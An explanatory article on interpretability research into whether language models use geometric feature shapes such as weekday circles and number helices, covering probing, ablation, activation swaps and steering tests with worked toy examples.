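# Training models to hold a feature on a chosen geometric shape, and testing whether they use it

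## Features on curves and surfaces, and what it means to use them

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. To do this, it turns every word into long lists of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have found that related concepts often fall on simple shapes in these lists. In several models, the seven days of the week lie in order around a circle, and whole numbers wind along a helix. More recently, some researchers have chosen a shape first and then trained a network to put a concept on it. In both kinds of work, a shape can be plainly visible in a network's numbers even though the network's later steps don't use it, and a picture of the shape can't show whether they do.

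### Tokens, layers and activations

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in much of this research, each weekday name is a single token. The model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. The lists then pass through 32 layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token's list to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

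Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this process in terms that much later work has adopted. A layer does not overwrite the list it receives. It adds its own output to it, so that after layer L the list at a given token is

h(L) = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer L.

This running sum is the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream by a linear projection, which computes certain weighted combinations of the numbers and discards all others. A single attention head often works with only 64 or 128 such combinations. The combinations span a subspace, a smaller space inside the large one, and different layers can pass different information through different subspaces of the same stream. Information stays in its subspace until some layer removes it, even if no layer reads it.

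An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one token or input. It can be pictured as a point in a space of, say, 4,096 dimensions, and "geometry" here means the arrangement of many such points. The axes of that space are arbitrary because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole residual stream, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behavior. A circle of weekdays therefore lies in a plane tilted relative to the axes, and researchers don't know in advance which plane it is. To find it, they usually train a probe, a small separate model that tries to recover a property of the input from the activations.

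### One direction or several dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that the activations encode, such as which weekday a sentence mentions. The simplest way to store one is along a single direction, with activations further along it indicating more of the property. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives truthfulness as an example. One averages the activations from several true statements, subtracts the average over similar false ones, and treats the difference as the direction for truth. This crude method works surprisingly often.

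Weekdays do not fit well on a line. If Monday sits at 0 and Sunday at 6, all neighbouring days are one step apart except Sunday and Monday, which are six steps apart. A circle removes the gap. Number the days from k = 0 for Monday to k = 6 for Sunday, and give day k the coordinates (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)):

| Day | k | cos(2πk/7) | sin(2πk/7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
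| Wednesday | 2 | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 3 | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 4 | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 5 | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 6 | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Neighbouring days are now all 0.87 apart, including Sunday and Monday. Counting forward one day also becomes a seventh of a turn. Saturday is five sevenths of the way round, and three more days add three sevenths. That makes eight sevenths of a turn, which ends at the same place as one seventh, Tuesday.

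*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposed a criterion for deciding whether a feature such as a circle is just two one-dimensional features side by side. A feature with several dimensions is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might split in the first way. A code with a separate slot for every breed of dog splits in the second way, since each dog fills only one slot. The weekday coordinates do not split in the first way because they are far from independent. If the first coordinate is −0.90, the second must be 0.43 or −0.43. Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues score how close a feature comes to splitting in either way. They acknowledge that their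 definition is purely statistical. It describes how activations are distributed, but not what the model does with them.

Numbers call for a shape that both repeats and grows. The simplest is an ordinary helix, with coordinates (cos(2πx/10), sin(2πx/10), x/100) for the number x. The last digit fixes the angle, so 7, 17 and 27 stand directly above one another, and the third coordinate rises with size. The helix that researchers have reported in language models is more elaborate. It combines circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, according to the survey of earlier work in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026). Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, write it out as a cosine and a sine of 2πx/T for each period T, followed by x/100. For T = 2 the sine is zero at every whole number, so they drop it, which leaves eight coordinates. Before any rescaling, the number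 37 becomes

(−1; −0.81, 0.59; −0.31, −0.95; −0.68, 0.73; 0.37).

The leading −1 marks 37 as odd. The next two numbers give its remainder after division by 5, the two after that give its last digit, and the final three give its rough size. As x increases, the point moves smoothly along a curve in eight dimensions.

In this field, a manifold is a smooth shape, such as a circle, helix or sphere, on or near which a feature's activations lie. The term can imply more structure than the data show. For example, the seven weekdays give seven clusters of points, and the researcher draws the curve through them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) stress in *Spokes, not a Ring* that everything between the clusters is interpolation until someone tests it.

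### Found and imposed geometry

Found geometry is a shape that researchers discover in a model that was not explicitly trained to form it. The weekday circle and the number helix are examples. Goodfire lists many more, including a curve for the years of history, surfaces on which image models arrange colours by hue, saturation and lightness, and a complicated manifold representing the tree of life in a genomic model. The usual explanation is that the training data have a matching structure. For example, neighbouring months appear in similar contexts.

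Imposed geometry is a shape that someone chooses beforehand and makes the activations take. The three ways to do this differ in how much control they give.

One is an extra loss. Training adjusts a network so as to reduce a number, the loss, which normally measures how bad its predictions are. A designer can add a second term that measures how far the activations are from the desired shape:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × mismatch with the shape,

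where λ sets how hard the second term pulls. Hong and colleagues call such a term a manifold prior and use one to pull numbers towards a helix. The pull is soft. If the shape gets in the way of good predictions, training can settle on a compromise. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, went further and fine-tuned a model on a geometric loss alone, with no term for its answers.

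Another way is to build the shape into the architecture or the input encoding. A designer can pass some of a layer's activations through a fixed formula that maps them onto a sphere, or encode input numbers as sines and cosines. The resulting activations cannot leave the shape, but later layers may still not use them if the same information is available by another path.

The remaining way to control the shape is to choose the training data. The designer selects tasks from which the shape should arise, without specifying it to the network. Hong and colleagues mention experiments by Park (2026) in which small transformers learned different tasks about the same city coordinates and formed different internal maps of the world. This is the loosest form of control, and only the designer's intention separates it from found geometry. Its advantage is that a shape that forms because it helps with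 a task is more likely to be used than one imposed by a loss term. But a shape may form for other reasons, since regularities in the data can produce a circle that doesn't help with any task.

### Three strengths of use

Philosophers and neuroscientists have argued about a very similar problem for decades. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts their positions by what an internal state must do to count as a representation. Some positions require only that the state carry information. Others require that the information be relevant to the system's goals or be in a format that later stages could use. The signals leaving the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but no simple readout can extract it, so they don't meet the format requirement. The most demanding position requires that the system actually use the information, meaning that the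 information has a causal effect on what the system does next.

A successful probe shows at most that information is present in a usable format, not that the model uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects. In the final layer, probes accurately recovered the count from the parts of the activations that correspond to the objects, but replacing those parts no longer affected the model's answer. In middle layers, replacing them flipped the answer even though probes recovered little. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports structured geometry in every layer, but that geometry directly influenced the model's predictions only in the later layers. A claim that a model uses a shape should therefore specify the layer.

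We call a geometry used if altering it changes the model's output in the way we would predict from the shape, and decorative if we can measure it in the activations but later computation does not depend on it. A circle leads to several predictions, and some can hold while others fail, so it helps to refine this definition by separating three strengths of use.

At the first strength, later layers respond to which of the seven positions an activation occupies. If we ask the model what day comes two days after Monday and move the activation from Monday's position to Thursday's, the answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday. The model is then using the position, but only as a label, so seven randomly scattered points would work just as well if later layers could tell them apart.

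At the second strength, the positions between the points have meaning. A position partway from Monday to Tuesday might represent late Monday, or uncertainty about which of the two days is meant. For this to hold, Gupta and colleagues require that ordinary inputs produce activations in the gaps and that those activations affect the output as an intermediate value would.

At the third strength, the network computes by moving a point along the shape. To find the day three days after Saturday, some layer rotates the point for Saturday through three sevenths of a circle, as in the calculation above. The circle must therefore be present where the network combines the day with the number of days.

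Both of the stronger kinds require the first, but neither implies the other. A model could rotate in exact sevenths of a turn and never land between two days. It could also store the time of day along the arcs between days but do its calendar arithmetic by a different method.

Experiments on weekdays show that a model can use the points on a circle without using the arcs between them. Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as what day is two days from Monday. At the weekday token, they set the two circle coordinates to those of a different day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions. The models' preferences shifted towards the answer that fitted the new day, and in early layers this worked almost as well as exchanging the entire activation, so the models do use the point. Gupta and colleagues tested the arcs in the closely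 related Llama-3.1-8B. When they pushed the activation halfway towards a neighbouring day, the hour that the model predicted for an event moved by less than 0.02 hours, or about one minute. An equally large push in a direction that separates late from early moved it by one to two hours. They also found no sign that the arcs represent uncertainty about which of two days is meant.

The third strength fails in the same model, for a reason one would not guess from the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers calendar questions by ordinary addition. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and only then converts 14 into February. It handles weekdays the same way. The addition happens around layer 18, at the last token of the question. Probes at that token cannot reliably recover a circle for the answer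 until layers 22 to 25.

### What depends on the answer

People want to do at least three things with these shapes, and each of them assumes some strength of use.

Researchers study geometric features in order to interpret models. Goodfire compares geometric structures to the data structures of a computer program, and argues that nobody can fully understand the program without them. That is plausible, but a data structure explains a program only if the program operates on it. Llama-3.1-8B represents the months in a circle, but someone who inferred that it calculates by rotating around this circle would look for the cause of its mistakes in the wrong place. Feucht and colleagues found that on many of the questions the model gets wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, it correctly computes the sum, 30, but fails to convert it into a month.

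They also want to steer models, which means changing what a model does by editing its activations while it runs. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved activations step by step along the fitted weekday curve, and the model's answers passed through the days in order. When they moved activations in a straight line between the same two days, the answers jumped between days that are not neighbours. This is good evidence that the curve is the better route from one day to another. It is weaker evidence about the stretches between days, because the edits were in layer 28, close to the output, and Gupta and colleagues saw the smooth transitions give way to steps when they edited layer 2. Editing a shape that the model does not use would have no effect, and an engineer who relies on the arcs between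 days to express intermediate values needs the model to use those arcs too.

Finally, researchers want to use shapes in training, hoping that a network given a good geometry will learn a task faster or better. As one would expect, Hong and colleagues report that a prior does not repair a geometry that the computation does not use. A gain in performance also does not by itself show that the model uses the imposed shape. The geometric loss of Todd and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on questions about months from 36.3% to 73.3%, but when they copied only the improved circles into the original model, accuracy reached just 37.3%. The training had evidently changed something else, and most of the benefit depended on it.

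## Tests that tell a used geometry from a decorative one

Researchers mostly rely on five tests to decide whether a network uses a shape. They probe for it, remove it, replace one of its points with another, move a point gradually along it, and check whether anything changes that should not. The later tests support stronger claims, but all of them can mislead. Their mistakes are easiest to see in networks small enough to work through by hand, where we know in advance which shapes they use.

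### Three networks that name a weekday

In a toy example, three networks only have to name the weekday they receive. Each stores day k twice, as the circle point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7) and as a one-hot vector, a list of seven numbers with a 1 in that day's slot and 0 in the other six. All three therefore have the same activations, but they differ in how they turn them into a score for each possible answer.

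Network A scores each day by the number in its one-hot slot and does not use the circle. Network B uses only the circle, scoring each day by the dot product of the stored point and that day's own point (the product of their first coordinates plus the product of their second). The stored day scores 1, its neighbours 0.62, the days two steps away −0.22 and the days three steps away −0.90. Network C adds A's score to B's. All three networks output the day with the highest score, break ties at random, and are always right.

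### Probing and shape fitting

A probe recovers the circle perfectly from all three networks, since their activations are identical, but in A the circle does nothing.

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, introduced a more exacting kind of probe, which compares several candidate shapes. The researcher first states how far apart any two items should be. For a circle, if y is an item's position as a fraction of a full turn, the intended distance is

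d = 2 sin(π × min(δ, 1 − δ)), where δ is the difference between the two values of y.

This is the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius 1, which again puts neighbouring days 0.87 apart. To test a line instead, one sets d = δ. The method then looks for a linear projection of the activations that reproduces the intended distances, and scores it on held-out examples by its stress:

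S = Σ (distance after projection − d)² / Σ d²,

with both sums running over all pairs of examples. A stress of 0 is a perfect fit.

Tiblias and colleagues applied this to questions about dates, durations and times of day. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, dates fitted a circle when the question was who did something first, and separate clusters when it was who was born in a given season. However, rival shapes often had similar stress, and the team needed 500 rounds of resampling to establish clearly which shape fitted best for each task. They suggest a model may hold several valid geometries of the same feature at once.

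Even a perfect fit is weak evidence when there are only a few items. Suppose we delete the circle from network A and keep the one-hot copy. A linear projection can still send Monday's slot to (1.00, 0.00), Tuesday's to (0.62, 0.78) and so on, forming a perfect circle with zero stress. It can also place the days around the circle in any other order. In a language model, where the averages for the seven days have 4,096 dimensions, some linear projection will almost always map them to any seven chosen points. Tiblias and colleagues found that their fits became much worse when they randomized the labels, so the method cannot fit arbitrary labels. For weekdays, though, a more informative control would consistently give each day the label of another day. If the fit is just as good, the original fit is not evidence of calendar order.

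Processing the data before the fit can also create a shape. An earlier paper reported that categories form polytopes (solids with flat faces, such as tetrahedra) in language models, and that hierarchically related concepts lie at right angles. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues obtained the same polytopes from random concepts, and the same right angles from random and even opposite ones. They trace this to whitening, a rescaling that equalizes the variation in all directions. In a whitened space with many dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. This criticism is weaker against a weekday circle that appears in a projection chosen without using the weekday labels, because seven randomly placed points have only a 1 in 360 chance of falling in calendar order around a ring, in either direction.

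A failed probe doesn't prove that the feature is absent either. The feature may be at another token or layer, or in a form the probe can't read, as in the vision models that count objects.

### Ablation

Ablation means removing part of an activation and measuring what the model can no longer do. If we set the circle coordinates to zero, A still names every day correctly, while B's seven scores all become zero, so B is right one time in seven. Researchers often replace a part with its average rather than zero to do less damage. For this circle the two methods give the same result, because the seven points average to zero.

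Network C also stays at 100% when we delete the circle, although it uses the circle in every answer, because the one-hot copy is enough by itself. The same happens if we delete only the one-hot copy. A researcher who tried each ablation separately would conclude that C needs neither copy, but it fails when both are gone. So an ablation that has no effect shows at most that the model can work without that part.

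Language models can be harder to test than C, whose second copy is always active. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites earlier work in which normally idle components took over after researchers ablated another component. Tiblias and colleagues saw something similar when they added random noise to the fitted subspace in the first layer, at the token that completes a date or time. Later layers still formed a vaguely organized version of the shape. Noise in later layers had a weaker effect, perhaps because the information had already spread to other tokens.

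When performance falls, the next step is to check whether any damage of that size would have had the same effect. The noise experiment includes a good control for this. Noise in as few as two fitted dimensions reduced accuracy, whereas noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the model needs the information in that small subspace, but noise would do just as much harm if the dates were in a jumbled order there. Tiblias and colleagues' conclusion that models actively use their manifolds to reason is therefore stronger than the experiment warrants.

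### Swaps and interchange accuracy

A swap replaces a value with another meaningful one. The researcher runs the network on a base input, replaces part of its activation with the same part from a source input, and lets the network finish. In this example, the base is Monday, the source is Thursday, and the researcher swaps only the circle coordinates. A still outputs Monday, which correctly shows that it doesn't use the circle. B outputs Thursday. In C, Thursday scores 1 from the circle, while Monday gets 1 from the one-hot copy and −0.90 from the circle, a total of 0.10. C also outputs Thursday, so the swap shows that C uses the circle, which ablation missed.

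If we had chosen Tuesday as the source, we would have missed it again. Tuesday would score 1, but Monday would score 1 + 0.62 = 1.62, so C would not change its answer. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output their hypothesis predicts. Here the hypothesis is that the answer follows the circle. The last row of the table leaves out pairs with the same day as base and source, because they would only measure ordinary accuracy.

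| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, nothing changed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct answers, circle set to zero | 100% | 14% | 100% |
| Correct answers, one-hot copy set to zero | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct answers, both set to zero | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Interchange accuracy of the circle | 0% | 100% | 67% |

C's circle holds all of the information, despite the 67% result. The swap fails for neighbouring days because the other copy outweighs the circle.

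We know which coordinates make up the circle in the toy networks, but in a language model we have to find them. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates why this matters with a small network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and decides whether both are 1. Its hidden layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, and its output is the sum of the two hidden numbers minus 1.8, with a positive result meaning true. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). If the first hidden number stood for the first input, copying it from the source into the base should make the output true, but the result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is false. If we first rotate the hidden layer back by 20 degrees, the same swap gives 0.08, which is true, because the network keeps the two inputs on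 separate axes that are tilted relative to the hidden coordinates.

Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that the network might follow and reserves some of the rotated coordinates for one of its variables. For each pair of inputs, a base and a source, the method rotates both activations, copies the reserved coordinates from source to base, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts only the rotation, to make the outputs match those of the algorithm under the same swap. High interchange accuracy on new pairs counts as evidence that the network follows the algorithm.

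### When a swap works for the wrong reason

Because DAS searches for a part whose replacement has the right effect, it can find one that the network does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues give the example of a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden numbers are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second plus the third. The first number has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. If we swap the component along the diagonal between the first and second numbers from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap gives the right output without changing the third number, which normally carries the value.

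They report the same illusion in GPT-2 Small. The task was to complete sentences in which two people go to a store and one of them gives the other something. DAS looked for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. Swapping along the direction it found in one MLP reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, yet swapping the whole activation of that MLP slightly strengthened the preference. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, the effect dropped to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream held up much better under the same check, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%. (Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.)

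Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check also rejects good directions. When they apply it to the third hidden number in the copying network, which everyone agrees is the right one, the output after the swap falls from 5 to 1.8. It falls because they do not rescale the shortened direction to unit length. Rescaling brings the output back to 5, but the misleading diagonal then gives 5 as well. Either way, the check can't separate the good direction from the misleading one in this network, though it did in GPT-2.

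Wu and colleagues also argue that there was little to explain in the MLP. The direction found there changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, compared with 70% for the residual stream, and they would count that as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure how far the model's preference shifts, since several components often share a task and three shifts of this size would together change the answer. Both points seem right. Wu and colleagues object to a factual recall experiment in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, arguing that one should train on many pairs and test on others. That is hard to dispute.

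Testing on new pairs does not remove the problem, however. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained an alignment map to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb is singular or plural, although gender has no such effect in English. The swaps worked on held-out sentences in Pythia-1b, a small language model. The map, which was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, had linked a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects to another that changes the verb. The same kind of map found a direction in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed to encode whether an addition requires carrying a one, a variable that a model might use. But removing the two dimensions involved reduced accuracy on additions only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Still, good performance after an ablation does not prove that the removed part was unused, as toy network C shows and Sutter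 and colleagues acknowledge.

Their other check is more informative. They moved activations to points all over the learned plane and recorded the output at each one. For a real feature (the subject's grammatical number), activations from singular sentences lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and likewise for plurals. For the false features, the inputs differed along one diagonal of the plane while the output changed along the other. A weekday circle should pass the same check, with Monday's unmodified activations lying where the model answers Monday.

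Another warning sign is a part of the activation whose effect is larger than that of swapping the whole activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses the whole swap as its reference point, since it involves no training and so shows what the network itself does. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. This rule is exact in Network C, which is linear. Swapping Monday's circle for Thursday's raises Thursday's score relative to Monday's by 3.80, swapping the one-hot copy raises it by 2.00, and swapping both raises it by 5.80. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS often selects such parts, because its usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. In one small model, a single learned direction just before the output had three times the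 effect of replacing the entire input. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, to match the effect of a full replacement. By this standard, even the effect of the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 is somewhat inflated, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream.

More flexible maps make the problem much worse. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, one can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for it if the map may bend the activation space arbitrarily. They also reached 100% interchange accuracy on the task with the two names in untrained language models with random weights. The proof does not guarantee that such a map will work on new inputs, but the experiment measured accuracy on held-out pairs.

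Researchers usually address this by allowing only linear maps. A circle lies in a flat plane, which a linear map can isolate, so some researchers' concern that linear maps would miss features stored in a curved form does not apply to it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. Researchers can reduce the danger further by choosing the plane from the activations alone, before they look at any effect on the output. No training objective then rewards finding a dormant pathway, although they could still find one by chance.

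### Steering along the shape

While a swap tests the points, manifold steering tests the path between them by moving an activation step by step along a fitted curve. Wurgaft and colleagues fit one curve through the activations and another through the model's output probabilities, then test whether movement along the first produces movement along the second. They also run the test in reverse by choosing a path through the outputs and searching for activations that produce it. They find that these activations trace out the curved shape, which guards against the researchers having merely drawn a convenient curve.

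A natural test is to compare steering along the curve with steering in a straight line. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a language model whose predictions follow a normal distribution, which must be steered to move the mean from 300 to 500 without changing the width. Steering in a straight line leaves the predictions much too spread out by the time the mean reaches 500, while steering along the curve keeps them at roughly the right width.

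Network B shows that steering along the curve can look clearly better even in a network that uses the circle only as seven labels. Halfway along the arc from Monday to Tuesday, both days score 0.90, so the answer changes smoothly from one to the other. No input to B lies between two days, and the smooth change comes only from scoring by dot products. On the straight line from Monday to Thursday, B outputs the same days in the same order as on the arc, but with less confidence. Tuesday and Wednesday lead the next-best days by 0.68 at the midpoint of the arc, but by only 0.15 at the midpoint of the straight line, which is much closer to the centre.

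To test whether the order matters, we can swap Tuesday and Friday on B's circle, so that the order becomes Monday, Friday, Wednesday, Thursday, Tuesday, Saturday, Sunday, and give the scoring step the new positions. B still names every day correctly. Its accuracy after zeroing the circle is still one in seven, and its interchange accuracy is still 100%. Before the swap, rotating any point by a seventh of a turn gave the next day. Now it does so for only three of the seven days, and no other fixed rotation does better. Since changing the order didn't affect B's results on these tests, the network used the points but not their order.

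The scramble has to ensure that no fixed rotation takes every day to the next. If we placed each day two steps after the previous one, a rotation of two sevenths of a turn would still do so. Of the 5,040 ways to assign seven days to seven points, only 42 preserve such a rotation, so a randomly chosen scramble will almost always work.

Even before the scramble, we rotated the point ourselves. B contains no step that rotates it, and a successful rotation shows only that the layout would allow a network to calculate this way. To show that a model does calculate this way, researchers have to find the layer that turns the point and check that the size of the turn depends on the number of days to add. A failed rotation is fairly strong evidence against this method at that layer, provided that the model reads the points there.

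### Unnatural activations and side effects

Any edit may produce an activation that no real input would. Suppose we keep Monday's first coordinate on the weekday circle, 1.00, and replace its second with Wednesday's, 0.97. The new point is 1.40 from the centre, well outside the circle. Network B outputs Tuesday, a day that appears in neither input.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that editing activations almost unavoidably produces some that natural inputs would not. If the activations for a class fill a disc, swapping single coordinates between them will sometimes produce points outside it, and the same is true of nearly every other shape. They also measured these departures for three common methods, including a version of DAS. A departure is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore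 it. It is a serious problem if it activates a part of the network that is inactive on all natural inputs, because the output may then change as expected through a mechanism the model never normally uses. They reduced the departures by adding a training term that pulls edited activations towards natural ones with the same feature values. This preserved interchange accuracy, but they caution that even smaller departures can still activate these normally inactive pathways.

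*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score the answers of other models, includes an automatic check that summarizes the natural activations by their mean and spread, and flags an edited activation if it lies more than two standard units from the mean. This works poorly for a circle because the mean is the centre, where no day lies, so an activation there counts as perfectly typical. Within the plane of the circle, the check would also miss the mixture of Monday and Wednesday, which is just under two units from the mean. For curved features, measuring the distance from the curve makes more sense.

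The remaining test, specificity, checks what else the edit changes. Swapping an entire activation usually passes the swap test, but it may also replace the month, the speaker and the topic, so we learn little about the weekday from it. A good way to test specificity is to ask the edited model other questions about the same text. Some answers should change. If the edit turns Friday into Saturday, for example, an office that was open may now be closed. If unrelated answers change too, either the subspace contains other features or the edit has damaged the model. Comparing the results with those of a random edit of the same size can help distinguish the two.

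A finding that an edit changes nothing else applies only to the contexts the researchers tested. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three possible answers, A, B and C. An edit correctly changes the answer from B to A when a separate context value is below 0.75. Above 0.75, the edited network answers C, although on natural inputs C requires a context value of at least 1. A researcher who tested only low context values would have missed this error. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing a range of them and reporting how far the edited activations depart from natural ones.

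## Months on a circle: geometry that comes from the statistics of text

Language models arrange the months in a circle without being trained to do so. The circle also appears in word embedding models such as word2vec, which cannot answer questions. These models give each word one fixed list of numbers, using only counts of which words occur near which others. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circle to a regularity in those counts.

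### From word counts to a circle

January occurs near February more often than near July. Karkada and colleagues counted such pairs in the English Wikipedia, a corpus of 2.7 billion words after cleaning. They found that the association between two months depends almost entirely on how far apart the months are, and hardly at all on which months they are. Their measure of association is

M = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j),

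where P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and P_i P_j is what that probability would be if the words were independent. M is 0 for a pair that co-occurs as often as chance predicts, and it always lies between −2 and 2.

Earlier work had shown that word2vec approximately factorises the table of all these values, meaning that it gives each word a list of numbers so that the dot products between lists reproduce the table as closely as possible. The best lists come from the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list with one number per word that keeps its proportions when we multiply it by the table, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it grows or shrinks. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate for every word, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, so the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues have the most effect on where the words lie.

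A table with only every second month is small enough to work through. Suppose M is 1.0 for a month with itself, 0.5 for neighbours, 0.2 for months two places apart and 0.1 for opposite months:

| | Jan | Mar | May | Jul | Sep | Nov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Mar | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| May | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Jul | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
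| Sep | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Nov | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last number wrapping round to the front. Mathematicians call such a table circulant. Now take the cosines of six equal steps around a circle, (1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5), and multiply them by January's row:

1.0 + 0.25 − 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.25 = 1.2.

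March's row gives 0.6, which is 1.2 times March's cosine of 0.5. The factor is the same for every row, so the cosines form an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.2. The matching sines, (0, 0.87, 0.87, 0, −0.87, −0.87), also form an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.2. The six months lie on a circle when each month's cosine is one coordinate and its sine is the other.

The table has four more eigenvectors. One has the same value for every month (eigenvalue 2.5), so it doesn't distinguish between them. A cosine and a sine that complete two cycles a year have eigenvalue 0.4 each, and one that alternates between 1 and −1 has eigenvalue 0.3. If we leave out the constant eigenvector, the circle accounts for 2.4 of the remaining eigenvalue total of 3.5, or 69% of the variation between months.

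Any circulant table has sines and cosines as eigenvectors, and its numbers determine only the size of each wave. When association declines smoothly with distance, as it does for months, the slowest wave is the largest, so a plot of the two main directions shows a circle. The faster waves bend this circle into a saddle in the third dimension.

Karkada and colleagues prove this for word embeddings. For large language models, they can only compare the predictions with the model's representations, but those of the months in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, match the predicted curves well. May is an exception in the Wikipedia embeddings because it is also a verb, so the team left it out when finding the main directions. Gemma 2 2B also misplaces May when the prompt is just the month's name, but the distortion fades from layer to layer if the prompt makes clear that May is a month. The years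 since 1700 form an open curve, as the theory predicts for a sequence that doesn't repeat. The curve has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so much text about those years that how often two years co-occur no longer depends only on the interval between them.

### Deleting the evidence

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends only on how often months occur near one another. They set every entry for a pair of months in the table to 0, the value for chance, although they describe this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for all 25,000 words. The months still lay in the right order around a circle, and their dot products closely matched the original values of the entries set to 0.

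The circle survives because many other words are seasonal. January and February no longer co-occur in the edited table, but both still occur near "ski", so the factorisation places them close together. To show this in the small example, we can give each of the six months one seasonal word. These words have the same pattern of associations as the months, both with the months and with each other. If we then set all the month-month entries to zero and compute a three-dimensional embedding, the months still form a perfect circle, with 67% of the original radius. With ten seasonal words per month, the radius is 92% of the original.

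Karkada and colleagues assume in their general proof that a hidden variable, the time of year, makes each seasonal word more or less frequent, and that the words are otherwise independent. The eigenvalues that produce the circle then grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. The number of deleted entries stays at 144, so with enough seasonal words the deletion has almost no effect. On the real counts, ten well-chosen seasonal words restored the order of the months, but the words "one" to "seventeen", which are equally common all year, did not.

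Removing or rewriting the training sentences that mention two months would probably do little to change a model's geometry, because the rest of the vocabulary would restore the circle. But Karkada and colleagues didn't train a language model on edited text, so we don't know how well the result carries over to that case.

### Distances along the curve

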